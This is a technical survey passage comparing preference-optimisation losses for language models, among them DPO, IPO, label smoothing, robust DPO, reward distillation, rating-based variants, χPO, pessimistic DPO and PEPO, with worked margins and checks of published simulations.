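If the policy itself supplies the responses, $\mu$ changes during training. Calandriello and colleagues introduced online IPO, in which the current policy generates both responses to each prompt and a trained preference model compares them. The squared loss is the same, but its gradient does not account for how changing the policy would change the samples.

Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ in the closed form shows where this process can come to rest:

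$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

Consider a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that its response wins, minus its own KL penalty, plus the opponent's KL penalty. Against a fixed opponent $\mu$, the best choice is the offline IPO optimum. The policy $\pi$ satisfies the equation above, so it is the best choice against itself. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium exists even when preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A equally often. If the reference policy is uniform over the three, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third.

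Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of the online loss points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself. One consequence, relevant to the ratio-only objection, is that when both responses come from the policy, the gradient of the average $h^2$ is exactly four times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Online IPO therefore has a real KL penalty, and if the policy drifts towards C, training will soon compare C with other responses. Like RLHF's penalty, though, this penalty gets very little gradient from responses that the policy has almost stopped producing.

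Sampling online does not limit DPO's target margin as IPO does. Under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, so the target margin still goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if raters are evenly split.

These results identify the policy at which online IPO stops changing, but they don't show that training reaches it. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the policy converges with high probability if $\beta$ is large enough relative to constants that depend on how the network represents policies. Below that threshold their proof does not apply, and they warn that training may be unstable. They remove the condition by adding a second penalty that keeps each policy close to a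 recent one, without changing the original reference.

Chen and colleagues find instability in a related process that solves the IPO problem completely in each round and samples the next round's pairs from the resulting policy. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.8, and the reference policy is fixed and uniform. If all samples come from the latest policy and $\beta$ is below about 0.17, the policy keeps oscillating around the equilibrium unless it starts there. A larger $\beta$, or mixing in samples from a fixed source, can restore convergence.

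Some trainers also replace the reference with the latest policy after each round. The bound on IPO's reward then applies only within each round, and the margins add up. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a strict form of strong transitivity, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response, for any $\beta$. With two responses and a certain preference, each round adds $1/(2\beta)$ to the margin over the original reference. At $\beta=5$, one round raises the preferred response's probability from 50% to 52.5%, and fifty rounds raise it to 99.3%, the same as one round at $\beta=0.1$.

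## Other objectives: graded preferences and stronger penalties

IPO gives every pair with one label the same target, $\beta h=\frac12$, however strong the preference behind the label. Later proposals either change that target, often so that stronger preferences get larger margins, or keep DPO's logistic loss and change the penalty. We can compare all these objectives by the margin that minimises the loss on a pair with a single label, in a model that can choose this pair's margin independently of the others. We check whether that margin is finite and whether it depends on how strong the preference is. DPO meets neither condition, because its margin is infinite for every such pair.

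### Allowing for wrong labels

The simplest change is to stop treating the label as certainly right. Label smoothing trains on each pair in both orders, with weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the recorded order and $\varepsilon$ on the reverse:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this version to Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, who proposed it in 2023 as conservative DPO. It is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair on which a share $1-\varepsilon$ of raters agree, so its minimum is at

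$$\beta h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With label smoothing at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the target for the $\beta$-scaled margin is 2.2 for every pair. Because this target is finite, $\beta$ again affects where training ends. A policy that starts at 50/50 between the two responses moves to 61% for the preferred one at $\beta=5$, while at $\beta=0.1$ the odds in its favour reach 3.5 billion to 1. IPO's target of one half matches label smoothing at $\varepsilon\approx0.38$.

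When a pair has many labels, the smoothed target does reflect the preference. If a share $p$ of the labels favour one response, the target for $\beta h$ is the logit of $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.32 to the target, about 12 times as much as the 0.03 added by raising it from 0.9900 to 0.9933. The same ratio is 1 for DPO and 30 for IPO, so label smoothing falls between them.

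The unreliability of a single label does not justify a finite margin. Chowdhury and colleagues start from a model in which each label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded order then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\beta h)$, which keeps rising with $h$ towards $1-\varepsilon$, so maximum likelihood still makes the margin infinite. The smoothed loss is an upper bound on this model's exact loss, and only the bound has a minimum at a finite margin.

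Chowdhury and colleagues object to label smoothing for another reason. Averaged over random reversals, the smoothed loss does not equal the DPO loss on the correct label. Their robust DPO removes this bias by subtracting the reversed term instead of adding it. With $\ell(h)=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, the loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In the average over reversals, the $\ell(-h)$ terms cancel and leave $\ell(h)$. On a single recorded pair, however, nothing cancels. Since $\ell(-h)=\ell(h)+\beta h$, the loss is equal to

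$$\ell(h)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta h.$$

The first part falls towards zero as $h$ grows, and the second falls without limit, so the loss has no lower bound. Its gradient never shrinks to zero. In the gradient-flow calculation used earlier for DPO, with $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a policy that starts at 50/50 reaches 99.99% at $t\approx57$, compared with 10,000 under DPO.

With many labels, robust DPO replaces the observed share $s$ with $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, 74% agreement becomes 80%, and agreement of 90% or more makes the target margin infinite. This correction is right if one label in ten is reversed, because even unanimous raters would then produce only 90% agreement. But with only a handful of labels, agreement will often exceed 90% by chance, and robust DPO's target margin is then infinite, while label smoothing's is finite.

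The method's error is guaranteed to shrink as $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reversal rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are reversed, and 25 times as much when 40% are. The proof assumes that the parameters and every response's score are bounded, which limits the margin before training begins. In practice, the trainer would have to impose that limit some other way.

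The correction is dangerous because of the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction applies to IPO, whose squared loss still has a minimum after correction, at $\beta h=\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$, or 0.625 when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### Taking the strength from a reward model

None of these losses can tell a 51/49 pair from a 99/1 pair when each has one label. For that, the trainer needs another source of information. Fisch and colleagues use a reward model and train the policy to reproduce its gaps, an approach they call reward distillation:

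$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta h_\pi(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when $\beta h=r(y_1)-r(y_2)$. This value is finite, and it is larger when the reward model scores the two responses further apart. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the training pairs cover all possible responses, the best policy under this loss is the RLHF optimum for the same reward. That policy makes every squared error zero, and with full coverage it is the only one that does. This argument does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

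The pairs do not need labels, so the trainer can generate as many as the budget allows and score them once, before policy training starts. This helps with coverage as well as strength, although no budget allows enough pairs to cover every response a language model can give.

As before, a reward model that memorises a single label per pair will pass on enormous reward gaps. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case in which the recorded winner has reward 1 and the loser 0. That gives $\beta h=1$, so the distillation loss matches IPO only if its $\beta$ is doubled. The comparison still shows IPO as distillation from a reward model that treats every preference as equally strong.

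Margin-adaptive DPO also trains a reward model first, but Rho uses it to weight the DPO loss. Let $g$ be the reward model's gap between the recorded winner and loser, which is negative when the model disagrees with the label. The loss is

$$-w(g)\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad w(g)=\frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)},$$

where the coefficient $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold $\tau$ and below 1 for larger ones. If the model disagrees with the label by $\tau$ or more, the weight is simply 1.

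Multiplying a loss by a positive number does not move its minimum, so with one label per pair the optimal margin is still infinite, as in DPO. The weight changes how fast the margin grows. When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight lies between one half and 2, so a pair takes between half and twice as long as under DPO to reach a given margin. Mild disagreement has a larger effect. At $g=-1$ and $c=4$ the weight is only 0.07, so training mostly ignores the label. For single-label data, discounting suspect labels in this way may matter more than distinguishing strong preferences from weak ones.

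Rho's first proposition is that the optimal $\beta h$ equals $c$ times the true reward gap. This result averages over both possible labels, weighted by their Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the proof covers only gaps below the threshold. In that range, the method exaggerates the gap by design. With $c=4$, a pair on which 73% of raters agree gets the margin that DPO would give a pair with 98% agreement.

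Above the threshold, the method is supposed to restrain the policy, but the restraint is slight. The reversed label keeps its weight of 1 there, and minimising the average loss gives

$$\beta h=\log\frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(-g)},$$

which is below $g$ by at most $\log 2\approx0.69$. At a gap of 7, the threshold in one of Rho's experiments, the target cannot fall below 6.3 however small $c$ is. Rho does prove that making $c$ smaller always makes the target smaller, which is true but doesn't say by how much.

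### Using ratings

Some datasets record a score for each response as well as which one won. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 assigned the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes three losses that use the rating gap $\hat\Delta$, the difference between the two responses' scores.

Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective, with weight $\beta/\beta_1$, where a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in them. Repeating DPO's derivation gives

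$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat\Delta\Big).$$

The rating shifts the curve sideways without giving it a minimum, so a single label still leads to an infinite margin. But the margin grows faster when the rating gap is larger. Under gradient flow with $\beta=\beta_1=1$, in the time a pair with no rating gap goes from 50% to 90%, a pair with a gap of 2 reaches 98%. Late in training, the difference in $\beta h$ between the two pairs approaches 2. Early stopping gives all pairs the same margin in DPO, but here it would give better-rated winners larger margins.

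Rating IPO (RIPO) applies the same shift to IPO's squared loss. Its minimum is at $\beta h=\frac12+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat\Delta$, which is finite and grows with the rating gap.

The third loss, ML-RDPO, treats a rating as a measurement. Viano and colleagues assume that the rating gap equals the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise of variance $V$, and that this noise is independent of the rater's choice. Maximising the joint likelihood of choice and rating means minimising

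$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\frac{(\hat\Delta-\beta h)^2}{2V},$$

which is the DPO loss plus a weighted distillation loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta h=\hat\Delta+V\sigma(-\beta h)$. When the rated gap favours the winner, the label adds at most $V/2$ to it, and adds less the larger the gap already is. Because the two terms are separate, the labels and ratings can even come from different pairs.

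The table gives the optimal $\beta h$ for three pairs with one label each, assuming that the reward model and the ratings are exactly right and that $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta_1=\beta$ and $V=1$.

| Objective | 55% of raters agree | 73% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, robust DPO, margin-adaptive DPO, RDPO | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Label smoothing | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
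| Reward distillation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| RIPO | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| ML-RDPO | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.61 |

The targets in the last three rows follow the reward gap, which has no upper limit under Bradley–Terry. If a preference really is near-certain and the reward model or rating reflects this accurately, the margin is as large as in RLHF, and the weakening that Azar and colleagues described returns. IPO and label smoothing prevent this with a fixed cap. Graded targets mainly solve the problem of labels that look more certain than the preferences behind them.

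Ratings also help with a statistical problem that near-certain preferences cause. In the bound that Viano and colleagues quote for DPO, the squared error contains a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This factor reflects the many comparisons needed to measure a near-certain preference. A rating measures the gap directly, so RDPO and ML-RDPO avoid the exponential factor if the ratings are accurate enough.

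To be accurate in a theorem about Bradley–Terry rewards, the ratings must also be on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters would prefer the higher-rated response. Nobody designed GPT-4's scores to fit that scale. In RDPO, the trainer can rescale the ratings through $\beta_1$. In ML-RDPO, $V$ changes only the ratings' weight, so the trainer would have to convert them beforehand.

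### A penalty on large probability ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, leave the preference side of DPO alone and strengthen the penalty. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Write $\rho(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the factor by which the policy has changed a response's probability. The chi-squared divergence is

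$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\rho(y)-1)^2\big].$$

The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities, whereas KL grows roughly with the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and the policy raises it to 10% while reducing the probabilities of all other responses proportionally. The KL divergence is 1.06 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

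This matters because a reward model learns from responses that the reference produces. Let $e(y)$ be its error. The policy's average error is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho\,|e|]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}\;=\;\sqrt{1+2\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

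In the example, a typical error of 0.01 on the reference's responses could become an average error of 1 under the policy, even though the KL divergence is only 1.06 nats. The chi-squared penalty grows faster than the possible error, so beyond some point moving further from the reference can't improve the objective through reward errors alone.

To get a loss on preference pairs, maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the two divergences:

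1. The combined penalty is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\rho)]$ with $f(\rho)=\frac12(\rho-1)^2+\rho\log\rho$.
2. At the optimum, the reward of each response equals the marginal penalty plus a constant $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, so $r(y)=\beta f'(\rho(y))+\lambda$.
3. Differentiating gives $f'(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$. Call this function $\phi$.
4. Subtracting the equations for two responses removes $\lambda$ and leaves $r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta\big[\phi(\rho(y_w))-\phi(\rho(y_l))\big]$.
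5. Putting this gap into Bradley–Terry gives the DPO loss with $\rho+\log\rho$ in place of $\log\rho$.

With the chi-squared divergence alone, the marginal penalty stays finite as $\rho$ falls to zero, so the optimum can give a response zero probability, and the equation in step 2 then fails. The logarithm in the KL term prevents this. Huang and colleagues show that any weight on the KL term above 0 and up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

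The new function limits how far any response can rise. The average of $\rho$ under the reference is 1, so some response has $\rho\le1$ and therefore $\phi(\rho)\le1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no other response's $\phi$ can exceed this one's by more than $R_{\max}/\beta$, so

$$\rho\le 1+\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

With rewards up to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio can be at most 11. The same argument for the KL penalty alone gives a bound of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Both penalties allow a response's probability to fall by a factor of order $e^{10}$.

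The main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. Let $J$ be the expected true reward, $n$ the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model can represent. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall is, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

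Here $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward gaps that any allowed policy implies, and $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^*$. For a policy that always gives the same response, $C=2$ if the reference produces that response half the time, and $C=1{,}000$ if it does so one time in a thousand. The result means that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

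The bound grows with the square root of $C$ only if the trainer chooses $\beta$ for a particular $\pi^*$. Otherwise it grows with $C$ itself. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the penalised optimum, that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and that the compared responses came from the reference policy.

### Certain preferences under χPO

χPO does not escape the argument of Azar and colleagues by having a larger penalty. With two equally likely responses, always giving the preferred one costs $\beta(\frac12+\log2)\approx1.19\beta$, which is still finite against an infinite reward. In terms of the loss, $\phi(\rho(y_l))$ goes to minus infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, so a single label again pushes the implied gap to infinity at any $\beta$.

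χPO gets its finite stopping point from a separate step, in which Huang and colleagues clip the implied gap so that the loss treats any value above $2R_{\max}$ as equal to $2R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and two equally likely responses, training at $\beta=5$ stops when the preferred response reaches 55%. Clipping $\beta h$ at the same value in DPO would stop it at 60%. The clipped gap is the same for every pair with one label, so it does not reflect how strong the preference is. Unlike IPO's target, the clip also does not pull the margin back if training on other pairs carries it further, because the loss is flat beyond the clip.

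The theorem isn't much use for near-certain preferences either. For 99% of raters to prefer one response to another, rewards must span at least 4.6, which makes $e^{2R_{\max}}$ about 9,800. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor, and the guarantee becomes empty as agreement approaches 100%. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

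For preferences just short of certainty, the stronger penalty makes a difference, especially when responses are long. At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF's optimum produced the earlier 200-token response half the time once the preference for it passed 0.999999. Under χPO's penalty, the same reward gap of 13.8 could raise the response's probability by a factor of at most 139, from about $10^{-60}$ to about $10^{-58}$. That is useless to a trainer who wants that exact response, but trainers more often want a kind of response. If the reference gives that kind 1% of the time in total, a factor of 139 is enough for it to dominate the trained model's output.

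χPO is therefore mainly an answer to poor coverage. Its authors also propose a variant that addresses both problems, for preferences that no reward function can reproduce. It trains a preference model and then improves the policy in rounds, using as each response's reward its expected win probability against the current policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. That reward is bounded, like IPO's, and the penalty still limits probability ratios. The theory is weaker, however. Huang and colleagues prove that with general preferences no algorithm can guarantee a good result merely because the data cover one good policy.

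### A penalty in the other direction

Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version of DPO, which adds a forward KL term, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, to the DPO loss. They aim to choose a policy that improves on the reference even under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

The forward KL comes out of a short calculation. For a given reward function $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the RLHF optimum. The best value of the RLHF objective is $\beta\log Z$, and the reference itself scores $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$. The largest possible improvement over the reference is therefore

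$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The least favourable reward function is the one that allows the smallest improvement, so its optimum is closest to the reference in forward KL.

This reasoning finds the worst reward first and then the best policy for it, whereas a cautious trainer must choose the policy first. The two orders agree if the set of plausible reward functions includes all weighted averages of its members. Fisch and colleagues omit this condition from their theorem, which can fail without it. Suppose there are two plausible reward functions, which rank two responses in opposite orders with equal gaps. According to the theorem, the best policy is the optimum for one of them, but the safest choice is to stay at the reference. For pessimistic DPO, the plausible set consists of all reward functions that fit the labels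 nearly as well as possible. If reward functions are otherwise unrestricted, this set includes the averages because the logistic loss is convex.

On a pair with one label the added term produces a finite margin. With two equally likely responses and $\beta=1$, the optimum gives the preferred response a probability of

$$q=\frac{2+\gamma}{2+2\gamma},$$

which is 75% at $\gamma=1$ and 99.5% at $\gamma=0.01$. The strength of the preference doesn't enter, so all such pairs get the same margin.

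The term also determines what happens to responses outside the data. If each response has its own logit, the gradient of the forward KL with respect to that logit is $\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. An unlabelled response receives no other gradient, so at the optimum it keeps exactly its reference probability. In the earlier example, where A is preferred to B, C is never judged and the reference is uniform, pessimistic DPO with $\beta=\gamma=1$ gives A 53%, B 13% and C 33%, whereas under DPO's loss C could take almost all the probability.

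For long responses the margin can still be enormous. At the optimum, $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ equals $\gamma$ times the drop in the rejected response's probability, which can't exceed its reference probability. If that reference probability is $2^{-200}$ and $\beta=\gamma$, then $\beta h$ is about 139. The policy as a whole has barely moved, because both responses had negligible probability before and still do. The danger is that responses share parameters, so a network that reaches such a margin on one pair will change its behaviour on many others. The forward KL penalises those changes only where they lower the probability of responses that the reference often gives.

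Minimising the forward KL is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the reference's own samples, and Huang and colleagues group this method with others under the name DPO+SFT. They object that the known guarantees for such methods assume a convex class of policies, which language models don't form. They prove that without this assumption, the method can fail to compete even with a policy that the data cover well. Their counterexample allows two reward functions but not their averages, and the theorem above doesn't hold for this kind of set.

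The objection is correct about worst-case guarantees when coverage is poor. However, the forward KL alone keeps the margin finite when a preference is certain, whereas χPO needs clipping to do so.

### Caution without knowing where the data came from

χPO's penalty treats the reference policy as a guide to which responses the data cover. In UltraFeedback, however, the responses came from many models, including GPT-4, so a response that is rare under the reference may be common in the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models instead. Their method is called PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation).

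PEPO divides the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a modified DPO loss. The policies share a frozen base model and differ only in small adapters, so the extra memory is modest. When answering a prompt, PEPO corrects the policies' probabilities to a common scale, gives each response the lowest of its corrected probabilities, and renormalises.

Suppose two members need no such correction and give three responses probabilities of 70/20/10% and 20/70/10%. Taking the minimum for each response gives 20/20/10%, which renormalises to 40/40/20%. The members' top responses tie at 40%, because each gets only 20% from the other member.

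Adding up these minimums over all possible responses is infeasible, but the system can still sample from the resulting distribution. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the probability that member gives it. In the example, it accepts half of its draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more, so Barla and colleagues also use a faster approximation that combines the members token by token.

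On the single-label test, PEPO's finite margin again comes from a limit imposed in advance. In the theory, policies must satisfy $|\beta h|\le2R_{\max}$, and with any finite shift in the modified loss, one label pushes its ensemble member to that limit. The shift is meant to make the estimate cautious, and it equals the logit of the observed win share minus the logit of the share after adding two imaginary defeats. When all the labels for a pair agree, the first logit is infinite and so is the shift, which makes the loss flat and leaves the label with no effect. Barla and colleagues set the shift by hand in their experiments.

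The ensemble doesn't add much protection here. If only one member has seen the label, taking the minimum stops the preferred response from rising above its reference probability before renormalisation, but the rejected response still drops by the full amount. At $\beta=0.1$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the rejected response's probability falls almost to zero. The analysis assumes that the members share repeated comparisons of the same pair equally, each getting at most a fraction $1/L$ of them, which is impossible for a pair with one label.

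PEPO's theorem, like χPO's, depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison, but it measures coverage against the true source of the responses. The trainer needs to know neither that source nor the coverage coefficient. However, the proof requires a separate probability for every response, and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which makes it meaningless for language models. With one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives an ensemble of 32 members, while the language-model runs did best with two or three.

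Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is to combine the two results in a DPO-like method that works for general policy classes and needs no knowledge of the data's source. They also acknowledge that PEPO's output is a rule for combining several models, so a developer can't use it as the starting checkpoint for another stage of training.

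## Simulations with three or four responses

When a prompt allows only three or four responses, a policy needs just one logit for each, so a researcher can train it for as long as necessary and check the result against an optimum worked out by hand. Azar and colleagues used only such simulations to compare DPO with IPO. Their main result holds up, but three of their other claims don't follow from the data they report.

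### A consistent ranking

The first simulation used three responses, with one label for each pair. The labels gave a consistent ranking: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. For each value of $\beta$, Azar and colleagues ran 18,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, using batches of nine labels drawn with replacement from these three. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

DPO put all the probability on a at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO's result depended on $\beta$. This matches the theory. The earlier calculation for a chain with all its implied comparisons gives IPO a margin of $\frac{1}{3\beta}$ between neighbours, so with an even reference the optima are:

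| Objective | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, any $\beta$ (limit) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| IPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |
| IPO, $\beta=1$ | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| IPO, $\beta=5$ | 36% | 33% | 31% |

Since the two runs share their labels, model and optimiser, only the loss can explain the difference. The simulation therefore shows that the failure exists and what causes it, but not how often it occurs in a language model. Here each response has its own logit, so nothing learned from one pair carries over to another through shared parameters. The policy is also trained on each label about 54,000 times, whereas a language model may be trained on it once or twice. The ten seeds don't help estimate how often language models would fail, because they change only the order of the same three labels.

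Even in this setting, a finite run can't confirm the claim for every $\beta$. On a single pair that starts at 50/50, plain gradient descent with the same learning rate and number of steps would reach only about 86% at $\beta=5$. Adam gets further but would also fall short at a large enough $\beta$.

The three labels could also have formed a cycle, in which case both losses have their minimum at the reference policy. If raters were evenly split on every pair, the labels would still form a consistent ranking three times out of four. In those cases, DPO would give all the probability to a response that is no better than the others.

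IPO's control over the policy depends on a sensible $\beta$. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) reused the three-response setting and found that the policy collapses onto one response under both DPO and IPO when the penalty is very small. They would prefer a loss that brings the policy closer to the raters' split as the penalty vanishes. They also prove that if DPO, IPO or any loss in a broad family improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference already matches the raters' split. For example, if the raters and the reference both split 80/20, DPO at $\beta=1$ moves the policy to 94/6 and IPO moves it to 84/16. This is a fault only if the policy should reproduce disagreement among raters rather than favour the majority's choice.

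### A response that never wins

Azar and colleagues describe a second simulation, in which DPO drives the probability of one response to zero at every $\beta$ because that response never wins a comparison. IPO lowers its probability only gradually as $\beta$ falls. But the dataset they print, both in the paper and in its November 2023 preprint, contains only two labels, a over b and b over a.

These labels can't produce the result. Response c appears in none of them, so its logit gets no gradient from DPO or IPO. The labels favouring a and those favouring b cancel out, except for small fluctuations that arise because nine labels can't be split evenly. With a uniform reference policy, the probability of each response stays near one third under both losses.

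The printed dataset is probably a mistake. According to the text, the run used two labels, did not compare a with c, and disturbed the probability of only one response. A dataset in which a beat b and c beat b would fit this description. On that dataset, DPO would drive b's probability to zero and leave a and c at one half each, while IPO would give b 0.3% at $\beta=0.1$, 23% at $\beta=1$ and 31% at $\beta=5$.

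The conclusion about responses that never win is still correct, since it follows directly from the DPO loss. It also matters more in practice than the first simulation, because in a dataset with one labelled pair per prompt, no rejected response has ever won.

### Which response DPO prefers

The published paper adds a third simulation, which the preprint lacks, with four responses and no certain preferences. Each entry below is the probability that the response in that row beats the one in that column:

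| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| $y_2$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| $y_3$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| $y_4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

Azar and colleagues report that, at $\beta=0.1$, IPO picks $y_4$, which beats every other response, while DPO picks $y_1$ because $y_1$ has a 99% win rate over $y_2$.

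DPO's optimum can be checked from its first-order condition. Let $P_{ij}$ be the entries of the table, let $\mu_j$ be the probability of sampling response $j$, and write $s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$. Setting the derivative of the population DPO loss with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}.$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $s_i$ for every response, so a response with a larger right side has a larger $s_i$. Under uniform sampling, the right side is the row sum divided by four, and $y_4$ has the largest row sum. Solving the equations numerically gives an $s_4$ about 0.85 larger than $s_1$. With an even reference and $\beta=0.1$, DPO therefore favours $y_4$ over $y_1$ by about 5,000 to 1, while IPO favours it by about 7 to 1.

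Non-uniform sampling doesn't explain the difference as long as the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same $\mu$, which is how Chen and colleagues model sampling. The right side of the equation is the win rate that IPO uses as its reward. So with the same $\mu$ and an even reference, the two losses rank the responses identically and differ only in how far apart they put them. If $y_2$ made up more than about 58% of the samples and the others shared the rest equally, both losses would pick $y_1$.

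DPO and IPO can disagree if some pairs are over-represented. If the pair $y_1$ and $y_2$ appeared about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO would switch to $y_1$ and IPO would still pick $y_4$. The paper doesn't report how often each pair appeared in this run.

Alternatively, Azar and colleagues may have meant the logit version of the ΨPO objective, which can differ from DPO here because these preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. With the printed numbers, $y_4$ still scores highest, by 3.30 to 2.40, but $y_1$ would score highest if the 0.99 were above 0.996. So a rounded or mistyped entry could explain the claim if they calculated the optimum from that objective.

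They also say that in this simulation DPO fails to stay near the reference as regularisation gets stronger. This doesn't follow from the table either. No preference in the table is certain, so DPO's margins are finite and shrink as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=5$, the optimum gives $y_4$ a probability of 29%, compared with 25% under the reference. If the run used only a few sampled labels, some pairs would have looked certain, which would explain this claim. Explaining the choice of $y_1$ would also require the pairs to have appeared unequally often.

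### A bet on a response outside the data

Huang and colleagues illustrate χPO with a four-response example that isolates a different failure. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons. The reference gives $a_0$ a probability of one half, $a_1$ and $a_2$ only $\frac{1}{2n}$ each, and $a_3$ the rest. The trainer knows that one of two reward functions is correct, but not which one. Both give $a_0$ a reward of 0.5 and $a_3$ a reward of 0. The first, which is the true one, gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0, and the second swaps them.

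With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and Huang and colleagues assume that the trainer ends up with the wrong one. At $\beta=0.1$, this has the following effect:

| Policy | $a_0$ | $a_2$ (wrongly favoured) | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
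| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

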